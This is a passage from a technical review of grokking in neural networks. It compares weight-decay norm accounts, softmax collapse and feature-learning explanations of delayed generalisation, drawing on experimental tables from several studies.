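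### From a norm ratio to a number of steps

Suppose the gradients after memorisation are small enough to ignore, so that each step only multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), with η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. If the weight norm is w_mem at memorisation, then after t more steps it is

w(t) = w_mem × (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ w_mem × e^(−ηλt).

Setting this equal to w_post, the norm of the general solution, and solving for t gives

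delay = ln(w_mem / w_post) / (ηλ).

Doubling either the weight decay or the learning rate should therefore halve the delay. The norms matter less, because they enter through a logarithm.

Liu and colleagues derived the inverse relation between the delay and weight decay in 2022. It held in their transformer over roughly two orders of magnitude for any given seed, although some seeds were consistently slower than others. In March 2026, Truong and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds of the same form for the delay, and called the result the norm-separation delay law.

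They work with the squared norm, V, which shrinks about twice as fast as the norm. The logarithm of its ratio is also twice as large, so the same delay in terms of V is ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ). The law as they state it leaves out the 2, which is acceptable for a proportionality but would double the predicted number of steps in a run.

In seven of their runs on addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the squared norm averaged 4,297 at memorisation and 307 after generalisation. Taking square roots gives norms of 65.6 and 17.5. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 1.32, and dividing this by ηλ = 0.001 gives a predicted delay of 1,320 steps. The measured delay averaged 950 steps. Using the ratio of the squared norms without halving its logarithm would have given a prediction of 2,640 steps.

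The predicted delay is too long at least partly because the network generalised before its weights reached their final size. After 950 steps of weight decay alone, the norm would still have been 25.4, about 45% above its final value.

Truong and colleagues publish almost the same prediction for this case, 1,322 steps. They say they used a shrinkage rate fitted to the data, but that rate would give about 1,900 steps, so they seem to have used the formula with the 2. They found that the squared norm approached its final level at about 0.14% per step. This is slower than the 0.2% per step that weight decay alone would produce, probably because gradients keep some of the weights large. Truong and colleagues instead compared the measured rate with ηλ, which is 0.1%, and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by about 40%.

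The derivation also doesn't explain how shrinking the weights could change the network's answers. In a simple network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by the same factor scales all the scores equally, so the highest score stays the highest. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves this problem for models whose output is linear in their weights. Some combinations of weights have no effect on the training answers but do affect the answers to other questions. The training gradient can't change these combinations, so weight decay shrinks them towards zero, while the gradient maintains the combinations that the training answers depend on. Under suitable conditions, held-out error falls as the combinations that don't affect the training answers shrink, and the time this takes is again inversely proportional to ηλ. For deep networks, Kim proves only an approximate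 version that holds late in training.

### How well the formula fits

Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. On addition modulo 97, they trained ten seeds at each of eight weight decay strengths. The norms below are square roots of their averages, and the last column compares their measured delays with the formula that includes the 2.

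| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Norm at memorisation | Final norm | Mean generalisation time (steps) | Delay against formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | 122 | 123 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 121 | 109 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 116 | 44 | 12,700 | 25% longer |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 101 | 31 | 4,900 | 6% longer |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 79 | 24 | 3,150 | 11% shorter |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 51 | 16 | 2,100 | 13% shorter |
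| 2 | 3 of 10 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 43,667 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | 15 | – | – |

The formula works well for weight decay between 0.1 and 1. A straight line in 1/λ accounts for 97% of the variance in generalisation time, and the errors in the last column are small for a formula with no fitted constants. The errors follow a trend, however, since the delay falls about twelvefold when weight decay increases tenfold.

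The failures at low weight decay are little evidence for or against the law. If the norm ratio is the same at λ = 0.01 as at 0.1, the formula gives a delay of about 97,000 steps, but Truong and colleagues stopped these runs after 15,000. The failures at high weight decay are more informative. In those runs the weights never become large, and at λ = 5 the network doesn't generalise at all.

The fit is much looser for the learning rate, η. If the delay were inversely proportional to η, generalisation time multiplied by η would stay roughly constant.

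| Learning rate | Mean generalisation time (steps) | Time × learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.8 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.6 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 10.0 |

The product rises sixfold. Truong and colleagues report that a straight line in 1/η explains 92% of the variance, but that figure depends mostly on the slowest runs, and the line gives negative times at the two highest learning rates. They suggest that the norm at memorisation may depend on the learning rate.

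The formula also underestimates the delay for multiplication, which at modulus 97 was 3,320 steps, about three and a half times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute the longer delay to larger weights at memorisation. The weights were larger, with a squared norm of 9,622, but the logarithm in the formula reduces their effect, and the predicted delay is only about 1,600 steps. The norm ratio is a better predictor within addition, where predicted and measured delays correlate at 0.91 across seven moduli. In sparse parity, the norm rose after memorisation and there was no delay, as the law predicts.

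Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied weight decay in a different setup. They trained a four-layer MLP on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, with three seeds at each weight decay strength and a limit of 400,000 steps. They used SGD (stochastic gradient descent) with momentum instead of AdamW. SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate without first dividing the gradient by its usual size, and momentum carries part of each update over into the next.

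| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay (steps) | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never memorised | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | never memorised | – |

The nearly constant last column is some of the best support for the inverse relation. Manir and Rupa emphasise that the useful range is narrow, since doubling the weight decay that gives the shortest delay leaves the network unable even to memorise. The lower end of the range is less definite because it may depend on the step limit. If the pattern continued, a network with a weight decay of 0.00001 would need about two million steps, five times that limit.

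The relation was much weaker in their transformers, which they trained with AdamW. None of three seeds generalised at a weight decay of λ = 0.01, but all three did at every strength from 0.1 to 5, a fiftyfold range. The mean delay fell from about 203,000 steps at 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5, then rose to 65,000 at 2 and fell to 24,000 at 5. Manir and Rupa call 5 the best value, but when they repeated the comparison with five seeds, the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both 1 and 5.

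### Holding the norm fixed

Varying the weight decay changes the norm but may also change other things, so in June 2026 Truong and colleagues controlled the norm directly. They trained a two-layer MLP on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, with weight decay 1. Without this control, the network generalised when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. This critical norm varied by only 1 to 2% across training fractions from 30% to 65%. At weight decay 3, it was about 49 and varied by less than 1% across a tenfold range of learning rates.

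This looks like a threshold the network has to cross. To test this, Truong and colleagues let the network memorise, then rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. They trained 16 seeds at each setting. The table also gives the times for a one-layer transformer, held at multiples of its own critical norm of about 37.

| Norm held at | MLP, median steps | Exponential with exponent 7.4 | Transformer without normalisation, median steps |
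|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × critical | 1,492 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 × critical | 4,077 | 4,530 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 × critical | 13,426 | 13,740 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 × critical | – | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 × critical | 27,925 | 41,700 | – |

The MLP generalised at every norm tested at this modulus, so no single norm is required. The time to generalise grew roughly as e^(7.4ρ), where ρ is the norm as a multiple of the critical value. Raising the norm by 10% of the critical value therefore roughly doubles the time.

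Truong and colleagues summarise the effect as nineteenfold, the ratio of 27,925 to 1,492. The exponent implies a larger effect over the same range, e^(7.4 × 0.45), or about 28-fold. The difference comes from the highest norm, where the time grows more slowly than the exponential. Up to 1.15 the two agree, with a measured ratio of 9.0 and a predicted one of 9.2. A few seeds at the highest norm had not generalised when training ended at step 30,000, but a repeat with a limit of 160,000 steps showed the same flattening. An earlier experiment had suggested that a high norm prevents grokking altogether, but its limit of 20,000 steps ended the runs too soon.

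An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm. The norm therefore had the larger effect, even though it varied over a much smaller range.

These results support the idea that the norm controls timing, but they are hard to reconcile with the derivation of the delay law. The derivation treats the delay as the time needed to shrink to the critical norm, so a network placed at that norm straight after memorisation should generalise almost at once. Instead, it took about as long as a network that was free to shrink on its own. Rescaling the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the critical norm, and then leaving them free to change also kept the time within about 15% of normal. The norm seems to affect how fast the general solution forms, which takes time even when the weights are already small enough.

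Truong and colleagues present the exponential as a complement to their earlier law and have not derived the exponent. The exponential may arise partly because larger weights produce larger leads for the right answer, and the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks exponentially with the lead. AdamW offsets some of this shrinkage by dividing by the usual size of the gradient.

Most of these runs used the simple MLP, which has no normalisation. The one-layer transformer in the table had none either, and its exponent was about twice as large. When Truong and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size, the effect largely disappeared. With layer normalisation, the overall size of the earlier weights hardly affects the output. Keeping the norm of the unembedding, the last set of weights, high delayed generalisation by at most about a factor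 of two. Manir and Rupa's transformers also had layer normalisation, which may be why stronger weight decay had so little effect in their runs.

### Late generalisation without weight decay

Many networks reach a general solution without weight decay, which should not happen if weight decay is what drives them there. The million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and neither did some of Gromov's networks. Liu and colleagues themselves saw a late, sharp drop in test loss without it, in a network that predicted a property of molecules and started with weights three times the usual size. They suggested that something else in training was acting as regularisation.

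In other cases the norm rises when, on this view, it should fall. As Truong and colleagues recount, Golechha (2024) found in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* that networks trained on images and film reviews could grok without weight decay while their norm increased. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) reported in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* that regularisation towards other properties, such as having few non-zero weights, can also lead to grokking. The weight norm often grew as their networks generalised.

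It remains to explain why weight decay so often seems necessary. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace the failures without it to rounding error in the softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. For scores z, the probability of the right answer y is

e^(z_y) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)).

Computers usually store these values with about seven significant digits. If a wrong answer scores 17 points less than the right one, its term in the sum is only about 0.00000004 times as large, and adding it doesn't change the stored sum. Once this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1 and the loss is zero. The gradient on the right answer's score is then zero too, so the question contributes almost nothing further to learning. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

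Scores become this large because a network that has memorised its training set can lower its loss simply by multiplying all its scores by a constant, which makes every answer more confident and changes none of them. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradients aligned strongly with the direction that scales up the scores after training accuracy reached 100%. Updates therefore mostly increase confidence, which delays generalisation, until rounding stops learning altogether. Weight decay counteracts this growth in the scores.

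Their main tests used an MLP on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With enough training data, the network began to generalise, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. The stop came later when they calculated the softmax at higher numerical precision and earlier at lower precision. They also produced a similar stop by setting the gradients for the right answers to zero.

More digits only postpone the problem, and the network trained on 40% of the table made no progress even at the higher precision. Prieto and colleagues therefore replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, equal to x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. For scores of 20 and −20, this function makes the larger term 441 times the smaller, whereas the exponential makes it more than 10^17 times as large. With this change, which they call StableMax, the same MLP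 grokked without weight decay while its weight norm rose substantially. Grokking therefore does not require the weight norm to fall, even on the standard task.

StableMax prevents the collapse but not the delay. To remove the delay, Prieto and colleagues altered the optimiser to discard the part of each gradient that only scales up the scores. Networks trained this way generalised quickly, without the initial period of overfitting. Under the norm account, this must be a different route to the general solution, since it doesn't depend on slowly shrinking weights.

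In both accounts, though, large weights and scores hold generalisation back. Softmax collapse may also explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks formed no general circuit without weight decay. Softmax collapse can't occur with squared error, which uses no softmax and penalises scores that overshoot their target. Prieto and colleagues note that earlier reports of grokking without regularisation came mainly from shallow networks trained with squared error.

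An instability in the optimiser can also end the delay. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found that very late in training, adaptive optimisers such as Adam can cycle between stable and unstable phases, and that the norm of the last layer's weights cycles with them. They could not derive these cycles from existing theory. In their runs without explicit regularisation, grokking came almost exclusively at the start of a "slingshot", and did not happen without one. The million-step run used Adam without weight decay, so slingshots are a plausible cause of its late jump.

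### Does grokking require AdamW?

Truong and colleagues argued in March that grokking also depends on the optimiser. They trained ten networks with plain SGD, using the settings that had worked for AdamW (η = 0.001 and λ = 1). All ten failed, and their weights shrank almost to zero before the networks had memorised anything. Truong and colleagues concluded that the optimiser must be able to separate memorising from shrinking, as AdamW does.

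Networks trained with SGD have since grokked in other studies. All five of Manir and Rupa's MLPs grokked at a weight decay of 0.001, with a mean delay of 26,800 steps. Kim trained an MLP on addition modulo 17 with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0003. The network had memorised its training questions by about step 400 and reached 90% held-out accuracy around step 10,500. That result came from a single seed, but Kim also tested 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum. Among the runs that reached 90%, the time taken was proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and β is the fraction of each update that momentum carries over.

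The strength of the weight decay explains the difference. AdamW moves each weight by an amount that depends little on the size of its gradient, so it can build up weights even when λ = 1. Under SGD, a weight keeps its size only if its gradient is as large as λ times the weight, which at λ = 1 means as large as the weight itself. Manir and Rupa's MLPs failed to memorise at λ = 0.002, and Truong and colleagues used λ = 1, which is 500 times higher. Momentum is unlikely to explain why the later runs succeeded, because in Kim's version it amplifies the gradient and the weight decay equally. The March result therefore applies to only one setting of SGD.

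### What survives of the weight-decay account

The inverse relation between weight decay and delay is the best-supported part of this view. It holds approximately for AdamW and for SGD with momentum, in several networks without layer normalisation, within the range where networks can both memorise and generalise. Grokking doesn't always require this relation, and the formula doesn't reliably predict how the delay changes with the learning rate or differs between operations.

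The relation also doesn't show that the delay is the time the weights take to shrink. Weight decay is often the main influence left after memorisation, so any change that depends on it would take a time roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). In one comparison by Manir and Rupa, shrinking alone clearly doesn't explain the delay. They trained two MLPs with the same learning rate and weight decay that differed only in their activation function. Both started at the same norm and generalised at nearly the same norm, so weight decay alone would have taken about equally long in each. The delay was 54,000 steps in one and 180,000 in the other, and the averages over five seeds were 45,600 and 196,800.

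At step 2,000 of a run on modular addition, after memorisation but well before the jump, Kim identified the combinations of weights that affected held-out answers but not training answers. If the network's internal representations had stayed fixed, weight decay should have shrunk this part of the weights at about the rate at which held-out loss later fell. It shrank several times more slowly than that, which Kim takes as a sign that the representations were also still changing.

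## The view that the jump marks a switch to learning new features

The third view is that the jump comes from changes in the network's internal representations, like those Kim's measurement suggested. Until these changes take effect, the network memorises using whatever its random starting weights already compute.

### Fixed features and learned features

A feature is a quantity that the network computes from a question on the way to its answer. If training moves the weights only slightly, from w₀ to w, the output is very nearly

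f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + g(x) · (w − w₀),

where x is the question and g(x) is the gradient of the output at the start, with one number per weight. The numbers in g(x) then act as fixed features, and training only decides how much of each to use. Researchers call this lazy training, or the kernel regime. If the weights move far enough to change g(x) itself, they call it rich training, or feature learning.

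A model with fixed features can fit every training answer and still fail on held-out questions. Suppose the training set contains 3 × 1 = 3, 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 × 3 = 9, and the held-out questions are 1 × 1, 1 × 2 and 2 × 2. One model has a separate adjustable number for each product. Training sets three of these to 3, 6 and 9 and leaves the others at zero, so its held-out answers are all wrong. A second model has one adjustable number for each factor and multiplies them. The training answers force these numbers to be 1, 2 and 3 (or −1, −2 and −3), so its held-out answers are correct.

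Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that one network can behave like the first model early in training and like the second later. Their network builds the table by multiplying matrices, which start as large multiples of the identity matrix. While the weights stay close to that start, each cell effectively has its own weights, and the network's predictions for unseen cells stay at zero. They trained it on 5% of a 97 × 97 table of ordinary products. It fitted those cells in about ten steps, but the error on the other cells fell only after about a million steps.

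### Structured embeddings and a critical amount of data

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early theory of this kind. Its team included all three researchers who wrote *Omnigrok*. They studied a simplified network for ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The network gives each number an embedding E, adds the two embeddings, and passes the sum to an MLP, the decoder, which produces the answer.

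If the embeddings satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so a model that learns to answer one question can also answer the other. Liu and colleagues call four such embeddings a parallelogram. Training can create parallelograms because it pushes together the summed embeddings of two training questions with the same answer, at least if the decoder gives different outputs for different inputs.

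With the numbers 0 to 3, training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 puts E₁ halfway between E₀ and E₂. Training on 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 puts E₂ halfway between E₁ and E₃. All four embeddings are then evenly spaced, so a network that also trains on 1 + 2 can answer 0 + 3 without having seen it. Without training on 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, E₃ could be anywhere and the answer to 0 + 3 would be arbitrary.

Below a critical amount of data, therefore, the training questions usually don't determine the whole arrangement. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated this threshold to be about 40% of the 55 possible questions, and trained networks had about the same threshold.

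The theory also explains why training time rises steeply near the threshold. Liu and colleagues replaced the real loss with the average squared mismatch over all the parallelograms that the training set implies. Under this simplified loss, each departure from even spacing shrinks as e^(−λᵢt), where the rate λᵢ depends on the training set. The departure that shrinks most slowly has rate λ₃, which sets a timescale of 1/λ₃. As the training fraction falls towards the threshold, λ₃ drops to zero on average, so this timescale goes to infinity.

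The measured times followed this trend only roughly. The simplified loss leaves out the decoder, which does the memorising, so it gives the time a structure takes to form, not the delay after memorisation. The critical amount of data here is the amount that provides enough constraints to single out the general solution. In Varma and colleagues' theory, it is the amount below which memorising is more efficient, even though the network could still represent the general solution.

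To study the delay, Liu and colleagues gave the embeddings and the decoder separate learning rates. With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the model memorised and never generalised. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced this outcome and those that produced generalisation without delay, which suggests that the outcome depends on how fast the two parts learn relative to each other. Their results for a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 were consistent with this. Its embeddings showed no visible structure while it was overfitting, and formed a circle when it generalised. With enough dropout in the decoder, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

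The timing of the circle's appearance is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues plotted only the two directions in which the embeddings varied most, and they acknowledge that such a plot can miss structure. They also found that some of the final structure was present before training began.

### Changing the output scale

A direct test is to change how quickly a network learns features and see whether the delay changes too. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, multiplied the network's output by a constant, α. With α = 100, a given change in the weights has a hundred times as much effect on the output, so the network can fit its training set with much smaller weight changes, and its features hardly change. Kumar and colleagues subtracted the initial output so that a large α would not cause enormous errors at the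 start of training, and divided the learning rate by α² to keep the early pace of training the same.

The main task was to predict half the square of a weighted sum of D random inputs. The network's starting features mostly represent plain weighted sums, which suit this task poorly. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features can learn the task with closer to D. With a number of examples between D and D², a lazy network should memorise first and generalise later.

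The network grokked under plain gradient descent with no weight decay. Raising α lengthened the delay before it generalised, and lowering α far enough removed the delay. With 50 examples the network failed to generalise, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalised without delay.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained the same network on the same inputs and changed only the labels. They ranked sets of labels by how well the starting features represented them. With the best-represented set, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th-ranked set the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. This is good evidence for the feature-learning view, because the optimiser and the size of the starting weights were the same in every run.

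### Changing the size of the starting weights

Lyu and colleagues instead varied the starting weights and derived the time of the switch. Their theory covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. They set the starting weights to α times a standard set, so α is now the weight scale.

Weight decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt) times the standard set after training time t, while their relative sizes hardly change. As long as this factor is large, small changes in the relative sizes have a large effect on the output, so the network can fit its training set with nearly fixed features. This stops working when the factor falls to about 1, which happens at

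t = ln(α) / λ, or ln(α) / (ηλ) steps.

This is the delay law from the weight-decay view, with α in place of the ratio of norms. Lyu and colleagues also proved that the switch is sharp when α is very large. The network still gives the fixed-feature solution slightly before this time, but slightly after it, the network comes close to a solution that meets the necessary conditions for having the smallest weights that fit the data. The proof does not guarantee that these weights are the smallest.

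For the multiplication table, with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the formula gives about 230,000 steps. The observed figure is roughly a million. The gap is unsurprising because the theorem describes the limit of large α.

On addition modulo 97, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with plain gradient descent on 40% of the table. It memorised its training questions within a million steps and generalised at around ten million. Raising α from 1 to 100 or weakening the weight decay delayed the jump. With no weight decay, the network still generalised in the end, but gradually.

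The late solution can be worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple classifier that at first spreads its weight over all the inputs and later concentrates it on a few. When only 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the label, the classifier grokked. When they chose a task that suited the early solution, test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. They call this misgrokking. Moving to a solution with smaller weights therefore improves test accuracy only if that solution suits the task.

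### What fixed features cannot do on modular addition

These results don't explain why the starting features of so many different networks are bad at modular addition in particular. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the symmetry of the task. Each number is an arbitrary token, so an untrained network is no more likely to group 3 with 4 than with 90. The starting features of a typical wide network can reflect whether two questions share a number, but not whether they share an answer. Modulo 7, for example, the features can reflect the 3 that appears in both 3 + 5 and 3 + 6, which have different answers, but not the fact that 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer.

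Scrambling the labels of the numbers would make learning from such features neither harder nor easier. The features therefore have to work equally well for every scrambled version of the table, and no fixed set can do this from limited data. By the theorem, any method with fixed features and this symmetry has an expected squared error at least half that of always answering zero if it trains on fewer than C × p² questions, where C is a constant. The whole table has p² questions, so the method needs at least a fixed fraction of them to get below that error, however large p becomes.

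A network that learns features needs a smaller share of the table as p grows. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that about p^(5/3) questions, a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table, are enough for it to generalise, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their experiments used twice p^(5/3) questions, which is 41% of the table for p = 113 and 26% for p = 433, and the networks still generalised.

The guarantee for feature learning has several conditions:

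- The network has one hidden layer of units that square their input.
- It fits the training set with a sufficiently large lead for each right answer.
- Its largest weight stays below a fixed bound as p grows.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that such networks exist by constructing a solution from waves. In their experiments, gradient descent with a very small penalty on the largest weight kept the weights bounded. They did not prove how long training takes to reach such a network.

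The negative result concerns squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while still giving the right answer its highest score. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out high accuracy with fixed features, although Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers trained with AdamW, because nobody has shown that AdamW starts out in the lazy regime.

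To check what happens in practice, they measured how far the tangent kernel had moved from its starting value. This kernel is the table of overlaps g(x) · g(x′) between questions, which shows how much training on one question changes the answer to another. The kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed greatly. They saw the same pattern in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW.

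Kumar and colleagues got a different result with a similar transformer. Its loss soon diverged from what fixed features would produce, which they attribute to weight decay, but the network still grokked. The two measurements are not equivalent, but they make it doubtful that the standard transformer memorises with truly fixed features. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the switch from lazy to rich training as sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

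### Is the switch a phase transition?

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that a network's hidden units change in the same way that water vapour condenses. When the vapour is compressed, droplets appear, and liquid and vapour coexist for a while. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition because the two states are distinct and the substance doesn't pass through a series of intermediate densities.

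In their theory of modular addition, the analogue of density is the strength of a particular wave in a unit's weights. At first, this strength fluctuates around zero in every unit. In the mixed phase, it fluctuates around a clearly non-zero value in some units and stays near zero in the rest, much as droplets coexist with vapour. Finally, it fluctuates around the non-zero value in nearly all units. The average output can therefore improve smoothly even though each unit makes a distinct change.

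However, the theory does not include training time. Rubin and colleagues consider networks trained with random noise until the distribution of weights stops changing, and ask how this final distribution depends on the noise, the amount of data or the width. For p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to 0.227 and ends at 0.175. The average error drops by 30% over this range. These figures come from solving the theory's equations, which assume that the network sees the whole table and include an extra penalty to keep the mathematics manageable. Rubin and colleagues did train networks to test the theory on a polynomial task, where a sharp transition appeared near the predicted noise level as network size increased.

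The theory therefore supports the claim that networks with and without useful features are in distinct states. It does not show that a network switches suddenly between these states during training, or explain why the switch happens late.

### Weight decay as the source of new features

It is not obvious why a network's features would keep changing once it answers every training question correctly. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets, and that the remaining error continues to train the features.

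They analyse networks trained with squared error and split the right answers into waves. Each wave has a strength Λ, which measures how easily changes to the weights can alter that part of the output. In a two-layer network with fixed features, the share of a wave that remains unlearned is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where λ is the weight decay, rescaled to match the size of the loss. If λ = 1, a wave with strength 98 falls 2% short of its target, and a wave with strength 2 falls 50% short. The network may still get all its training questions right, since the right answer only needs the highest score. The largest relative errors are in the waves that the starting features represent worst.

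When the features can change, the remaining error strengthens the wave while weight decay weakens it. Pracher and colleagues derive

dΛ/dt = 2λ × (ay / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ).

Here y is the size of the wave in the right answers, and a measures how strongly the remaining error increases Λ. Because 2λ multiplies the whole right-hand side, the wave grows at a rate roughly proportional to the weight decay when λ is small. The number of steps is then proportional to 1/(ηλ), as in the other theories.

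Growth stops at Λ = −λ + √(λ² + ay). With ay = 100, this limit is 9.05 for λ = 1 but only 4.14 for λ = 10. If generalising requires a strength of 5, the network with the stronger weight decay will never generalise, however long it trains. The equation thus explains both why moderate weight decay shortens the delay and why strong weight decay prevents generalisation.

The derivation follows one wave at a time and assumes that a is positive and roughly constant. It also requires a network without biases or normalisation, which excludes standard transformers. Pracher and colleagues therefore tested transformers separately, in a map of 1,890 runs on addition modulo 23. They also made a larger map for a two-layer MLP. Every run trained on 368 of the 529 questions, using plain gradient descent and squared error.

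| | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 7,560 (84 × 90) | 1,890 (42 × 45) |
| Steps per run | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Learning rate, η | 0.1 to 100 | 0.005 to 1,000 |
| Weight decay, λ | 0.000005 to 0.002 | 0.0000001 to 0.001 |
| ηλ at the edge of generalisation | 0.00011 | 0.000017 |
| ηλ at the edge × steps per run | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Both maps have the same layout. Where the learning rate η and weight decay λ are both low, the networks only memorise. They generalise in a band next to this region, and training fails beyond the band, at high learning rates or strong weight decay. In the transformer map, the edge between memorising and generalising closely follows η = 0.000017/λ over a thirtyfold range of weight decay, so halving the weight decay doubles the learning rate needed to generalise.

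At the edge, the jump comes just before training ends. Among the transformers that generalised, the median value of ηλ times the number of steps needed to reach 80% held-out accuracy was 0.92. With a limit of 60,000 steps, this puts the edge at an ηλ of about 0.000015, close to the fitted value. At the median, weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight to about 40% of its original size by the time accuracy reached 80%.

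Pracher and colleagues label a run as grokking if training and held-out accuracy both end above 90%, even if they rose together, so their maps don't measure the delay between the two. Each point on a map is a single run, and all runs of a given network type start from the same seed.

The maps are also weak evidence that growing features cause the jump. To fit the MLP's edge, Pracher and colleagues had to choose a starting strength and a threshold that differ by only 0.03%, and multiply the predicted time by about 25. They treat these numbers as adjustable coordinates rather than as measurements of feature growth. The fit supports the dependence on ηλ but gives little evidence of how much the features change.

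Their intervention is better evidence. They trained 40 pairs of MLPs on addition modulo 97, with the same data and starting weights within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one member of each pair had an extra penalty that pushed its tangent kernel, averaged by answer, towards that of a separately trained network. Both members then trained with the same loss. The networks given the penalty reached 50% held-out accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Better early features therefore brought the jump forward, even though it came long after the penalty had ended. The penalty changed many waves at once and may have had other effects, so this experiment does not test the equation for a single wave.

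### Grokking without a neural network

Late generalisation does not always mark a switch to new features, because some models that cannot learn features also grok. Pracher and colleagues list several. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai found grokking in linear estimators and later in logistic models, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in Gaussian processes. Xu, Vardi and Safran proved in 2026 that it occurs in ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on the squared weights, when gradient descent trains a model with more weights than examples.

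In such models, weight decay can slowly remove parts of the solution that don't affect the training answers, as in Kim's analysis. Feature learning is therefore not necessary for grokking in general, but it could still be necessary for modular addition, where fixed features are a poor explanation of the eventual success given the theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues.

Feature learning can also produce the late jump without a neural network. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), as Pracher and colleagues recount, Mallinar and colleagues studied recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic. These machines alternate between fitting the training data with fixed features and measuring which directions in the input affect the output most, then give those directions more weight in the next fit. The machines grokked, and features with a repeating, circular pattern emerged after the training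 loss had vanished.

### Where it agrees and disagrees with the weight-decay view

Both views predict that large starting weights lengthen the delay and that moderate weight decay shortens it. They also predict the same dependence of the delay on 1/(ηλ), which Pracher and colleagues point out also holds in models with fixed features. Measuring how the delay changes with weight decay therefore can't distinguish between them.

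The feature-learning and weight-norm views differ when the speed of feature learning changes but the starting norm does not. If the feature-learning view is right, a smaller output scale should shorten the delay. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits from *Omnigrok*, where unusually large starting weights had created a delay. Lowering the output scale removed the delay without changing those weights. It also removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

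Kumar and colleagues also varied the output scale and weight decay in that transformer. With an output scale of 0.5, the network grokked at weight decay 1, but the delay vanished at weight decay 5. When they kept the stronger weight decay and raised the output scale to 1.4, the delay returned. They suggest that weight decay helps push the network out of the lazy regime because it shrinks all the weights, which disturbs the fixed features.

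The views also disagree about whether the norm has to fall. It rose when Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23 with no weight decay, as it did in the StableMax runs of Prieto and colleagues. But Kumar and colleagues used squared error and plain gradient descent, so their result doesn't show that the norm is unimportant under AdamW and cross-entropy.

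Feature learning may also explain the longer times at higher norms in the runs where Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed. Larger weights make training lazier, so the network would learn features more slowly. Truong and colleagues did not measure the features in those runs, so this remains a conjecture.

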